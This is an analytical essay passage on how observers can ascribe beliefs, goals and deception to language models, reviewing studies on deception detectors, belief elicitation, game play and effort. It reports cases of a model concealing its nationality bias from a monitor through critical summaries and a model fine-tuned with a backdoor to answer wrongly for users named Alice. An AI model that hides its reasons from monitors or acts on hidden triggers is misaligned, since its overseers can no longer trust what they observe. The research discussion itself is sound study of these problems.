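Even in a single conversation, several descriptions may fit what a model does. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) encountered this problem when looking for clear examples of a model trying to deceive someone. To label an example, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

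Behaviour that looks strategic may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. We could test this by seeing whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner is clearly sceptical. They raise the same question about a model that summarised loan applications. Researchers rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of criticising some applicants. Both explanations fit the summaries, so we would need to change the information the model has about the monitor and see whether the summaries change too.

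Researchers often get a model to deceive by having it role-play in a fictional scenario, which causes a different problem. We could describe the model as wanting to create a false belief, or as wanting only to follow its instructions and play the part well. We would predict the same dialogue either way. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only when the story ends or the character's aims conflict with the assistant's, so we can't use an experiment that stays inside the story to choose between them.

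A prompt may also change what the model believes. If a model contradicts something it wrote in another conversation, we might call it a liar even though it gave its honest opinion both times. Smolin and Wilder's method suggests checking whether the model's bets and decisions change along with its stated probability, as they should if the prompt changed its belief. If only the stated probability changes, a lie is more likely. But a careful liar would change its bets too, and we would then measure a coherent degree of belief that the model didn't have. Block's lookup machine would also produce coherent answers, so this test can't establish what is happening inside the model.

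### Predicting behaviour in new settings

A description that has worked in every conversation so far may fail in the next. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers if the user's name is Alice. An observer who had watched it talk to a thousand users with other names would say that it wanted to give correct answers. The observer would confidently expect it to answer the next user correctly, and would be wrong if that user was named Alice.

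Smolin and Wilder's strongest evidence concerns this problem. For the 12 questions with stated stakes, they replaced the separate formulas with a single one:

logit P(yes | *z*) = α + β × (logit(*z*) − logit(τ)).

Here τ is the threshold that the question implies, and α and β are the same for all questions. The researchers fitted the formula to two of the three wordings and used it to predict answers to the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted answers in the remaining one. They then combined the two tests, so that the observer had seen neither the wording nor the domain before.

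When the researchers estimated *z* from the model's other decisions, predictions for the most capable models remained very good, with concordance close to 1 and R² of roughly 60% to 80%. For less capable models, predictions were much worse than when the observer had already seen similar questions in the same domain. They also had a lower R² when the researchers estimated *z* only from the answers about likelihood and used it to predict decisions in Werewolf.

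With a degree of belief and a stated threshold, we can calculate an answer to a new question, which we couldn't do with a list of reflexes that had a separate rule for each question. But the rival description, which uses a risk score and a cut-off, lets us do this too. The observer also still needs some of the model's answers about each new case, and every case called for one short decision about a yes-or-no fact. Smolin and Wilder leave other tasks to future work.

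#### From choices to games

The evidence about goals is more mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' choices in 15 standard tests of preferences with their play in three games. One was a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. The researchers gave the models 24 personas with different priorities, then estimated how much weight each gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

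A player who contributes little may be selfish or may fail to think ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences together with imperfections such as looking only one round ahead, repeating the last move or sometimes choosing at random. Including these imperfections predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning, which supports Stich's advice to allow for imperfect reasoners. Preferences estimated from the standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but the description fitted to one game, including the imperfections, helped predict behaviour in the others.

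Arghal and colleagues found similar stability in grid worlds, where a model pursued its goal about as well after changes to the grid that left the task equally difficult. Its performance changed more when the difficulty changed, which an observer could easily mistake for a change in its goal.

#### From choices to work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to seven models' choices among outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality. The functions correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked highly in some cases and low in others.

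The models didn't work harder for outcomes they ranked higher, though we might expect an agent to work harder for what it wants more. A panel of other language models, which wasn't shown the promised outcomes, preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. A forecaster who knew a model's utilities could save about 0.69 bits in predicting each choice between outcomes, but only about 0.0004 bits in predicting which piece of work the panel would prefer.

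The models could have written better, since the panel preferred their work about 77% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make an effort. Work done for a harmful cause was worse than work with no cause attached, and won only about 40% of the comparisons. We could predict this by describing the models as agents that don't want to help with something harmful. We could also predict it from the design description, because the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid.

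The result shows that an observer can know a model's ranking of outcomes very well and learn almost nothing from it about how hard the model will work for each outcome. This doesn't mean the models have no preferences, since people may not write a better essay for a charity they slightly prefer either.

Unlike bacteria and thermostats, language models can answer questions about a new situation before they act in it. In the example from Bellot and colleagues, an observer couldn't tell which treatment a medical AI would choose for an unfamiliar group of patients, because two models of the world fitted all the data. If the AI were a language model, the observer could ask how well it expected each treatment to work. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the strongest models' answers would be a good guide to their choices when they face a single, clearly stated decision. On Zhou and Ackerman's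 writing tasks, asking the models which outcome they preferred would not have helped.
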